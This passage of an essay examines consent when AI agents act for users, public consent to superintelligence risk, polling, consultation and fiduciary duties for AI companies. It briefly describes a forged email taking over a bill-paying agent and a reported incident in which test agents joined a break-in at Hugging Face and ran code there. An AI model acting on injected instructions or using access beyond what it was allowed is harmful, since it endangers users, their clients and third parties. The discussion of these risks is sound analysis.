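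Do Not Track, an older signal, had no such law behind it. When Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012, Yahoo refused to honour it from that browser, arguing that it didn't express the user's own choice. Yahoo sold advertising and had an interest in ignoring the signal, but its objection had some merit. Still, refusing takes less understanding than consenting, so a browser needs much less justification to refuse on Ana's behalf than to consent for her.

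Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a person can give, review and withdraw consent through a registered company called a consent manager. She might use one to let a bank see her statements from another bank, and later to withdraw that permission. Rules issued in November 2025 require managers to act in a fiduciary capacity towards their users, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and handle the data in a form they can't read. The law treats consent given through a manager as the user's own. But the consent must still be specific, informed and shown by a clear affirmative action, so a manager that assumed a user would agree, without asking her, would probably not satisfy the Act.

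### Whether an agent's click binds its user

AI agents can even click "I agree" themselves when they reach a page of terms in the middle of a task. For example, if Ana's electricity supplier moves its bills to a new website, her agent might accept the site's terms in order to pay.

In the United States she is probably bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. She may dispute a clause that the site hid, or argue that the agent malfunctioned, but she can't escape the contract just because she never saw the page. The Act lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a company's software, but it is less clear whether this helps when their own software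 made the error.

Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether the winning side had known of a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program only followed his instructions. That reasoning is hard to apply to Ana, who programmed nothing and whose agent doesn't behave the same way every time.

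European privacy law is harder to satisfy, because the GDPR requires a specific and informed indication of the person's own wishes. If Ana had told her agent exactly which uses of her data to accept, its click might qualify. If it accepted a training licence only because that was the quickest way to pay the bill, it would be hard to call this her wish. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring most websites to accept consent and refusal through automated signals, which would make it much more important whether an agent is following its user's instructions or guessing what the user wants.

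The same difference matters morally. When Ana tells her agent to pay a bill, she may authorise it to accept ordinary billing terms, but not to give away her clients' manuscripts.

### Whether the proxy is any easier to judge

A proxy needs to know more than the user or look after the user's interests, and ideally should do both. An employer usually knows more than the user, while a parent usually looks after the user's interests. Software can also help because it doesn't get tired and accept requests without checking them. But its checks are useful only if it applies the right preferences to an accurate description of the request.

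If Ana delegates her consent to an AI, she must trust a second system she can't evaluate. If the company that sold her the bill-paying agent also supplies the program that consents for her, there is no independent check. A rival company's program might be better, but it could run on the same underlying model and fail to detect the same forged email. Researchers have begun to test whether agents are loyal to their users, but Ana would also need someone to interpret those results.

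Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, find this problem in a plan for biobanks, which store tissue samples for research. The plan would keep a tamper-resistant record of how researchers used each sample, and a language model would answer donors' questions about the record. But the model can make mistakes, and donors who could see the record only through the model could not catch them. Alexiou and colleagues suggest giving donors direct access to the record as well. Ana should similarly have a plain list of everything her agent has accepted, kept somewhere the agent can't edit.

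I don't think this difficulty rules out consent by proxy, because a proxy can be much easier to judge than the system it deals with. Ana can understand a browser setting that always refuses. She can also test a more capable program before relying on it, by giving it twenty requests she has already answered and counting how often its answers match hers. An unconscious patient can't test a proxy this way. The test would show whether the program can predict her preferences, but not whether it would detect a trick in a new request.

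Ana's sister is a better person to decide whether the agent may read Ana's inbox. Ana has known her all her life and can rely on her good will without understanding her work. But the sister can't assess tests that the company never published, or predict unforeseeable changes. She might well say no, or agree only if the agent sees nothing but bills.

On this view, Ana's company could rely on her sister's consent if Ana had asked her sister to decide and the company had answered the sister's questions honestly. Ana's own click is no more valid as consent because someone better placed might have agreed, and neither sister can consent for Ana's clients.

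## The view that the public must consent as well as the user

Ana's clients never agreed to her use of an AI agent, but it puts them at risk too. An attacker who took control of it with a forged email could send fake invoices from her account, and her clients might pay them because they trust her. Some critics of the AI industry conclude that a company needs more than its users' agreement. They argue that anyone who faces a serious risk from a system should have a say in it, and that the public must consent if the system endangers everyone.

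### What a user cannot waive

The technology ethicist Brian Green uses driverless cars to make this argument in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (2023). The buyer signs forms that protect the manufacturer, but nobody asks for the consent of the pedestrians the car might hit.

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted by her phone. Uber and its operator had agreed to the test, but their agreement could not release either of them from a duty to Herzberg, who had not agreed to it.

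Green admits that sending everyone in the United States a consent form would be wildly impractical. He wants elected officials to look after the public's interests instead. Herzberg's case suggests this may not protect people much. Arizona's elected governor had welcomed Uber's tests and suspended them only after Herzberg died.

AI agents can also harm people who have no part in a test. According to a summary on the campaign website *Do not accept*, Reuters reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents in an OpenAI test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran their own code there. OpenAI could accept risks to its own computers, but it could not accept them on Hugging Face's behalf.

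The argument is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task, which several companies are trying to build. If they lost control of it, people who had never used a chatbot could die along with the customers, and nobody could avoid the danger by declining to buy the product. Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can consent to an unpredictable system. If he is right, the problem is worse, but the argument about third parties doesn't depend on his, because a company that understood its system perfectly would still need to justify endangering people who hadn't agreed.

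### The reply that everyone imposes some risk

People routinely put each other at risk without asking, by driving to work, cooking with gas or shopping with a cold. If they needed permission from everyone they might hurt, they could hardly do any of these things, so any right not to be put at risk must have exceptions.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguishes risks that people impose on one another from risks that only one side imposes. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, so an ordinary driver has no special complaint about the others. A pilot, though, imposes a risk on the people below that they don't impose on the pilot. If the plane falls on a house, Fletcher thinks the owner deserves compensation even if the pilot flew carefully.

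Ana's agent might pass this test one day, if nearly everyone uses a similar agent and her clients' agents endanger her about as much as hers endangers them. A company building superintelligence fails the test. Its staff would presumably die in a catastrophe too, but the risk isn't reciprocal, because a farmer in Malawi, for example, does nothing that could wipe them out.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. Others may override that right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the person's advantage. Someone who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries, so she may have to accept the risk from traffic. The farmer might likewise benefit from free medical advice from a chatbot. But that benefit comes from AI that already exists, and it doesn't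 explain why he should also bear the risk of building something far more powerful.

### The reply that people would agree to fair rules

Contractualists judge a rule by whether everyone could reasonably accept it. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that this depends on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose a disease kills one child in a thousand, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in a million. If ten million children get the vaccine, it will probably kill about ten of them. But it cuts each child's risk of death by a factor of a thousand, so every parent has a good reason to accept it.

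Driverless cars could pass this test as well. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles of its trips and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers. If that is roughly right, pedestrians have reason to want more of these cars on the road. They had no reason to want Uber's prototype in 2018, so whether a driverless car passes depends on the particular car and not just on the type of technology.

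Frick's approach has more trouble with catastrophes. Imagine a village of 1,000 people where each person faces a separate 1% risk of death from a new factory. About ten people will probably die, and the village will survive. Now imagine that the factory has a 1% chance of exploding and killing all of them. Each villager's risk is still 1%, and the expected number of deaths is still ten:

1,000 × 1% = 10

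The second factory could kill everyone in the village, leaving nobody to mourn the dead or learn from the mistake. A villager might reasonably care about that as well as about her own odds. If only each person's odds matter, however, the villagers have no more reason to reject the second factory than the first.

People also need to know the odds before they can say what risk they would accept. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. An American's chance of dying in a road crash in a given year is about 1 in 8,000, though the comparison is rough because the researchers weren't estimating the risk for a single year and many gave much lower figures. A healthy twenty-year-old could reasonably refuse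 a 5% risk that a dying patient hoping for a cure would accept, so there may be no rule that everyone would agree to.

Even if there were a rule that everyone would accept, that would not amount to consent, just as Ana's neighbour can't take her bicycle without asking, even if she would have said yes. What people would accept can help show that a rule is fair. A company that relies on it is therefore claiming to have treated people fairly, and should stop claiming to have their permission.

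### The reply that benefits compensate

A third reply is that people can be compensated for the risks they bear, with money or useful technology. This could work for Ana's clients. If one of them lost $500 to a fake invoice and the company promptly refunded it, the client would have little to complain about.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered why society shouldn't allow people to cross one another's boundaries as long as they pay compensation afterwards. Two of his reasons are relevant to AI. People would live in fear of some harms even if they knew they would be compensated, and a payment that only covers the victim's loss leaves all the profit with the person who crossed the boundary. Someone who learns of a risk only after the event can't bargain over its price, as a window cleaner can by demanding extra wages for working on a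 skyscraper.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. The settlement may have been fair to them, but it could not compensate her. No company could pay everyone it harmed in a global catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay.

Benefits in advance avoid this problem, because a person can benefit from a new medicine before any disaster happens. But using the medicine doesn't show that she accepted it as compensation for the risk, and some of the people at risk would get little or nothing. The three replies are reasonable for the small, reversible risks of daily life, and probably for some of the risks from Ana's agent, but they are much less convincing for a large risk of death that a few companies impose on everyone else.

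### The Statement on Superintelligence and "Do not accept"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from 2026, repeats both conditions.

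The conditions are separate, so the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe, for instance because it would put most people out of work. But the Statement doesn't explain how strong the support would have to be, who would measure it, or whether one country's public could decide for other countries. "Buy-in" is also looser than "consent", because people can come to accept a technology after a company has imposed it on them, whereas consent has to be given beforehand.

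In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under such a treaty, governments would decide for their citizens, much as Green suggests.

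MIRI's campaign *Do not accept* applies the complaint about unread terms to the whole public. Its website presents the risks of AI as a contract that companies have signed everyone up for. The terms include accepting that the companies' AIs are "already escaping our control" and that the technology "will very likely kill everyone". Below each term is a reminder that visitors don't have to accept it, and at the end they can add their names to those who refuse. An anonymous commenter, rcc (2026), quotes MIRI's chief executive in *rcc's Shortform* as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence.

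That is true, though the public never formally agreed to cars or electricity either. Superintelligence differs in the size of the possible harm, so the campaign depends heavily on its claim that everyone will probably die. Many AI researchers think this is much less likely. rcc complains that the campaign never defines superintelligence and that its film doesn't explain why it would be dangerous. A visitor could therefore click "Do not accept" with as little understanding as Ana had when she accepted.

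But the two clicks aren't equally suspect if Bromwich's point about patients who refuse treatment in ignorance also applies here. The campaign only needs to show that people haven't agreed. It would need much better informed visitors to show that the public had considered superintelligence and decided against it.

### What the polls asked

Polls reach people who would never visit a campaign website. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute released alongside the Statement. A year later it asked registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). Two of the other polls from September 2026, by the AP-NORC Center and Quinnipiac University, asked about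 AI in general. Their results are in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | People surveyed | What it asked about | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
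| Bryson Gillette, 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, 2026 (Labow) | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; about 25% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Adults nationwide | What US AI companies should do, with four options | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

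The results depend a good deal on the choices people had. The 64% in the first row combines the 30% who never want superhuman AI with roughly a third of adults who would allow it under the right conditions. Respondents had also just read a description in which critics warned of "extreme risks" and supporters promised "enormous benefits". The description was more balanced than those in many campaign surveys, but respondents could have been alarmed to read that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks.

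The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 5% of people wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The other 95% included people who were unsure and about 11% who would let development go ahead through normal business processes. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in a press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which the poll doesn't quite support.

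It is less clear whether Americans want to stop AI or only slow it down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The same people may hold both opinions, depending on the options a pollster gives them. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both.

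There is more agreement on safety rules. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 81% thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). It is easy to choose safety, though, when respondents aren't asked what they would give up for it.

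A poll can't give or withhold consent, because nothing happens when a respondent chooses "never". But these polls are good evidence that the American public hasn't given its support to superintelligence, so a company can't treat public silence as agreement. They also raise some difficulty for Green's proposal, because many people would prefer that someone other than their elected representatives make decisions about AI. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither political party to handle AI well, and in the 2025 survey people preferred scientific organisations and government regulators as decision-makers.

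None of these polls surveyed anyone outside the United States, where most of the people at risk live.

### Consultation before emergency research

If polls can't establish a group's consent, the group needs another way to give it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with twelve people, including activists and data workers, who affect AI systems without having any direct agreement with them. It offers a useful way to compare methods by describing participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then be able to agree or refuse, and finally have some power over the outcome. Many public consultations inform people without letting them refuse or giving them any power over the outcome.

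Since 1996, US researchers have had to consult communities before running some emergency medicine trials without patients' consent. A person who is bleeding to death can't consent to a trial, and her family may not arrive in time. The Food and Drug Administration's rule, 21 CFR 50.24, lets researchers enrol her anyway if her condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and she could benefit directly. The researchers must first consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from. They must also publicise the plans and the results.

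One such trial, which began in late 2003, tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured patients at 29 American trauma centres. Hospitals held public meetings and advertised the study, and anyone who didn't want to take part could wear a bracelet that said so. This gave people who had heard about the trial a real way to refuse, but few people order a bracelet in case they're in a car crash. The community as a whole couldn't veto the study, because the hospital's review board made the decision.

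Bioethicists objected that some patients would keep receiving PolyHeme for up to twelve hours, even after reaching a hospital with plenty of real blood. The trial went ahead, and 13.4% of patients given PolyHeme died within thirty days, compared with 9.6% of the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but the FDA declined to approve the product. Other trials under the rule have gone much better. RAMPART, published in 2012, found that paramedics could stop prolonged seizures at least as well with an injection into the thigh as with an intravenous drip, which takes longer to set up.

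The rule seems defensible because it applies only when individual consent is impossible and the patient herself might benefit. AI companies usually can't claim either excuse, since their users are conscious and no emergency forces them to release a product immediately. If a hospital that can't ask its patients must at least consult the community, it is hard to see why a company with plenty of time to ask should owe the public less.

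### Indigenous control over data

Some Indigenous peoples claim more than a right to be consulted. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing it was for a diabetes study. The researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", which the university could read very broadly. In 2010, the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples.

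Better individual consent forms would have solved only part of the problem, because a finding about inbreeding or migration reflects on the whole tribe, including those who gave no blood. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, therefore give Indigenous peoples collective authority over data about them, as well as a share of the benefits. Under rules like these, a researcher may need permission from both the person and the tribe.

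Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has applied the idea to AI. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading aloud, and about 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. It regards itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and its licence lets it refuse projects that wouldn't benefit Māori. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy the recordings.

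So the speakers could decline to take part, and the organisation they trusted could refuse on behalf of the group. This gave them much stronger control than a public meeting would, but it couldn't stop anyone from gathering Māori speech elsewhere. When OpenAI released its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, it reported training it on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked the Māori people.

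A tribe or language community also has recognised leaders and fairly clear membership, which makes it easier to find someone who can give or refuse permission. The public at risk from superintelligence includes everyone on Earth and has no such leaders.

### Public input into an AI's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the rules for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to resemble the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the models use to judge and revise their own answers, and its staff had written the existing one. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

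The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then wrote a constitution from the remaining ones that had broad support across different groups of voters. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more weight on balanced information and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social bias, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its commercial models.

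This gave participants a real if modest influence on a product that millions of people use. They could reject a principle, such as one about when the chatbot should give medical advice, but they couldn't reject the chatbot itself, and Anthropic was free to ignore them. Ajmani and colleagues think people can't reach the top rung of their ladder without the ones below it. They would presumably not call this meaningful participation, because participants had some power over the outcome but could never refuse the system. That judgment may be too harsh for an experiment about how a chatbot should behave, but it would be fair if a company offered the same exercise as evidence that the public had consented to its next model.

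### Majorities, ignorance and vetoes

If a government gave the public a binding vote on superintelligence and 60% voted yes, the other 40% would still not have accepted the risk of being killed. A majority can decide how to spend taxes, but it can't waive a minority's right to life, just as Ana can't waive her clients' right to privacy. For people who regard consent as a waiver of individual rights, this objection seems decisive. It shows that a vote can't waive everyone's rights the way a patient's signature waives her own.

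The objection that a majority cannot accept a danger on behalf of the minority has less force when the majority votes no. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times. Farmers who wanted to plant those crops lost an opportunity, but the vote exposed nobody to a new danger. Refusing superintelligence could do more harm, because somebody may die of a disease that it would have cured. In a 2025 survey, 58% of adults considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Still, failing to save a stranger with a technology that doesn't exist yet is usually less serious than killing one with it, so there is reason to require more agreement to develop superintelligence than to refuse it.

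Another worry is that the public knows no more about AI than Ana does. If her click is suspect because she didn't understand the system, 100 million equally uninformed votes don't look much better. The polling evidence is only partly reassuring. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 79% of people who scored high on a test of what AI could already do thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who got those right had already heard alarming news about AI, so the link between knowledge and concern is partly a result of how the firm measured knowledge. Respondents who worked in AI, or described their knowledge as advanced, were more open than others to unrestricted development.

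A better answer is that groups can learn before they decide. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were alarmed by Harvard's plans for a laboratory to study recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The city council paused the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents without expertise in the field to investigate. After several months of hearings with scientists on both sides, the panel recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than federal guidelines required, and the council agreed. The panel could give the question more time than most voters could have spared. Unlike Ana, it also had the power to make experts answer its questions while the riskier experiments were paused.

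The panel still couldn't have discovered facts that no scientist knew. Whether anyone can test an advanced AI well enough is a separate problem. The Statement allows for this by asking for scientific consensus as well as public support.

Finally, requiring everyone's consent would block nearly everything. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson notes that medical consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment, which works because her refusal doesn't stop other patients from being treated. A veto for everyone affected by a new railway or power station would let one person stop it for everyone. Blocking a project can also harm people. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, letting one pedestrian keep them off the road would lead to injuries to other pedestrians.

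Few supporters of public consent want unanimity, so the word "consent" is a little misleading. They want a fair public decision that companies must obey, including a decision to refuse. Such a decision can make it legitimate to impose some risks on people who voted against them, as traffic laws do, but other risks may be too severe for any majority to impose. A referendum on every piece of software would make little sense, but the case for one is stronger when more people could die and when the harm would be harder to repair.

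On this view, Ana's consent covers only the risks to herself. The company may expose her clients to the agent only under public rules that give their interests proper weight. A program that pays bills probably doesn't need its own public vote, but if the company wants to build a superintelligence next, it can't treat Ana's consent to the agent as a vote in favour.

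## The view that companies should owe duties whatever users agree to

Public rules can protect Ana as well as her clients. When she buys a kettle, she doesn't study the wiring, because the law forbids manufacturers to sell kettles that electrocute people, and no notice on the box can change that. Several legal scholars want to treat digital companies similarly. Ana could still click to accept the terms, but the company would owe her certain duties whatever she had agreed to.

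### Murky consent and its four duties

Solove describes a "consent dilemma" in which people can't consent meaningfully to most uses of their data, because they know too little and companies ask them too often, but a law that overrode every badly informed choice would leave them with hardly any choices. He would keep consent but give it less force. He calls the doubtful permission between full consent and none "murky consent", and it would give a company only a limited licence that it could easily lose.

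Solove even thinks that asking for clearer consent can backfire. People who click "accept cookies" mostly want the pop-up to go away, but the click gives the company a record of express consent, and it may then use their data more boldly than if it had only posted a notice. He would rather keep companies nervous, and he proposes four duties to do so.

A company must first obtain consent appropriately, which means without trickery and by a method that suits the risk. A posted notice may be enough for a trivial risk. For serious risks, the company should use warnings and other steps that slow people down. Ana's company could remember her preferred language without interrupting her, but it should interrupt her before she connects a payment card to a program that reads strangers' emails.

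A company's use of a person's data must also match what people would reasonably expect. Solove points out that under many privacy laws, a company that wants to train AI on its customers' data can do so by saying so in its privacy notice. Under this duty, that disclosure would not be enough if customers had no reason to expect the training. One weakness of the duty is that expectations change. If every company trained its models on people's inboxes, people would come to expect it, and the duty would no longer prohibit it.

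The duty of loyalty requires the company to put Ana's interests before its own. Solove thinks this duty would invalidate clauses that make people use arbitration instead of suing, unless the arbitration left them with as much power as before.

Finally, consent is invalid if it exposes people to an unreasonable risk. Solove notes that people may consent to become firefighters but not to buy dangerously flammable products, and that a supermarket may sell them unhealthy food but not tainted food. A large risk can be reasonable if the benefit is large too. The duty to avoid unreasonable risks also covers risks to society, so it could protect Ana's clients, who never agreed to anything.

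Courts and regulators would work out the details case by case, and Solove regards the resulting uncertainty as an advantage. A small developer might disagree, because Google can afford lawyers to tell it what a court will probably find reasonable, while a start-up may abandon a useful product.

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, accepts most of this but thinks he gives up on contract law too soon. She would borrow a test from *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), a case about an in-flight internet company's terms. The court asked whether customers would have realised they were agreeing to more than a purchase, whether the site made the terms easy to find, whether the button's design played down the terms' importance, and whether the company drew attention to clauses that took away customers' usual rights. Under this test, a customer could be bound by some clauses but not others.

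Elvy also objects to varying the required quality of consent with the risk. It isn't clear what counts as high risk, and she thinks a company relying on consent should have to obtain it properly every time. A hidden clause, such as one making Ana liable for everything the agent does, would fail her test. But the company could pass by displaying the clause in large red letters, and Ana still wouldn't know how a forged email could take over her agent. The other three duties would protect her even then.

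### Keeping consent, or giving it up

Levinson and Pozen sort responses to failures of consent into four strategies. Lawmakers can lower the standard, as when courts treat a click as agreement to terms nobody read. They can abandon consent in some area and replace it with mandates, bans or penalties. They can strengthen the rules that protect consent, as the GDPR does. Or they can change the conditions that make good consent hard to give, for example by reducing the power of the largest technology companies.

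They classify fiduciary duties for technology firms under the second heading, abandoning consent. Solove would presumably object, since he says privacy law can't exclude consent without becoming too paternalistic. His proposal combines several of the strategies. It accepts poor-quality consent, improves how companies ask for it, and prevents it from deciding most of the important questions. Elvy's test belongs with the rules that strengthen consent.

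Levinson and Pozen offer a way to decide when to stop relying on consent. Consent is part of what makes sex acceptable, but in data privacy, they suggest, people mostly value it as a means to other goals, such as protection from exploitation. If consent keeps failing to achieve such goals, and other rules could achieve them without unreasonable drawbacks, the case for relying on it is weak.

Ana's agent involves both kinds of consent. She doesn't care about clicking "I agree" for its own sake, and would happily swap it for a guarantee that nobody will misuse her email. But it matters to her that she, and not a regulator or her bank, decided to let software handle her money. A law could remove the need for the click and still leave the decision about her money to her.

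### Companies as information fiduciaries

The law treats doctors, lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, who must act with care and loyalty toward people who have to rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending this idea to online companies. A client tells her lawyer things that could ruin her, and usually can't check whether the lawyer is doing a good job. Balkin argues that people depend on companies such as Google and Facebook in much the same way. The companies know a great deal about their users, reveal little about themselves, and encourage people to trust them. He concludes that they should not use what they learn about their users against them.

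Balkin wouldn't give online companies all the duties that doctors have. People don't expect a search engine to warn them about their drinking, as a doctor might, and users of free services know that the company has to earn money. He also chose the fiduciary model for a constitutional reason. American companies often claim that privacy laws violate their freedom of speech, but a lawyer who sells a client's secrets can't use that defence. If online companies are fiduciaries too, he argues, the law can restrict what they do with users' information without violating the First Amendment.

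In an article for *The Atlantic* that year, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the example of a map service that sends drivers who ask for the best route past a pancake restaurant because the chain has paid it $20. They suggested exempting companies that accepted fiduciary duties from many state and local privacy laws.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen attacked the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If users would be better off spending less time on Facebook but shareholders would benefit from users spending more, the directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen ask readers to imagine a doctor who earns most of his income by helping other businesses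 sell things to his patients. Telling him to be loyal to his patients would do little good if he could keep earning his money that way.

Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies. A company could call itself a fiduciary, stop a few of its worst practices, and keep collecting data for advertisers. They preferred to consider banning certain ways of making money, or increasing competition so that users could go elsewhere.

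Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders have never allowed directors to break the law. A chemical company can't dump poison in a river even if this would raise its profits, and a law that required loyalty to users would limit directors in the same way. If some kinds of targeted advertising are incompatible with loyalty, companies would have to stop using them. He saw no conflict between duties of loyalty and competition law, since lawmakers could adopt both.

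This answers the legal objection, but the practical one is harder to answer. Loyalty is more difficult to inspect than poison in a river, because it depends on thousands of small decisions about rankings, defaults and training data, which managers make in private while their bonuses depend on revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. That helps only a little, because users can't sue to enforce the balance.

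AI companies can face the conflict even if they sell no advertising. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers betray their users' trust when they let an interest in keeping people engaged shape how a system responds. A company creates this conflict if it trains a chatbot on signals that users kept chatting rather than signals that they benefited, and doing so breaches the duty of loyalty even if no one is harmed. The paper recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that train and evaluate the model, and having outsiders review the training, both of which an inspector could check.

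Some software companies already accept such duties. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) notes that companies selling software to American lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise their customers could lose the legal privilege that keeps clients' communications secret. He found no comparable promise in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. So companies can sell a loyal service when customers insist on it, but Ana has much less bargaining power than a law firm.

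### What loyalty would require of Ana's agent

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes four obligations of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents. The obligations would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and at first mainly in sectors such as health care and finance. Companies would owe them, rather than the software, because software has no money to pay damages.

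The company would have to tell Ana about any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee from an electricity supplier. It also wouldn't be allowed to steer her towards its own products or partners in ways that seriously damaged her interests. Disclosing the fee wouldn't be enough because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, a user often never sees the options her agent rejected, so she can't tell whether a disclosed conflict affected its choice.

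Under the third obligation, the company could use what it learned from Ana's inbox only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. It would also have to get her approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

Two of the four obligations therefore still rely on consent. This is reasonable for a single payment, because Ana can judge whether she owes her plumber $400. It works less well for training, because she would again be unable to evaluate the request. Solove's duties could help by invalidating her consent if the training went beyond what people expect or exposed her to an unreasonable risk.

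Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect users' lawsuits to enforce loyalty on their own. If an agent books an affiliated hotel for $30 too much, its user loses little and will probably never notice. They want Congress to require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, and to limit agents to the data that each task needs. If Ana asked only for help with her bills, her agent would not be allowed to read her clients' manuscripts.

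Congress has not yet passed such a law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would set up a register of trusted agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm users. It was still a discussion draft in August.

### Testing whether agents are loyal

A duty of loyalty would be easier to enforce if someone could measure loyalty. Greenwood tried to measure it with 47 invented situations, 40 involving consumers and seven involving businesses. He gave a model a contract listing its duties and a file of permissions, such as a $200 limit per purchase and a list of approved shops. The model then received a request, such as to recommend a television when it would earn a 3% commission on one brand. Simple programs checked its answer for specific behaviours, such as offering the user a chance to confirm a purchase, and a second model compared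 the whole answer with a description of what a loyal agent would do.

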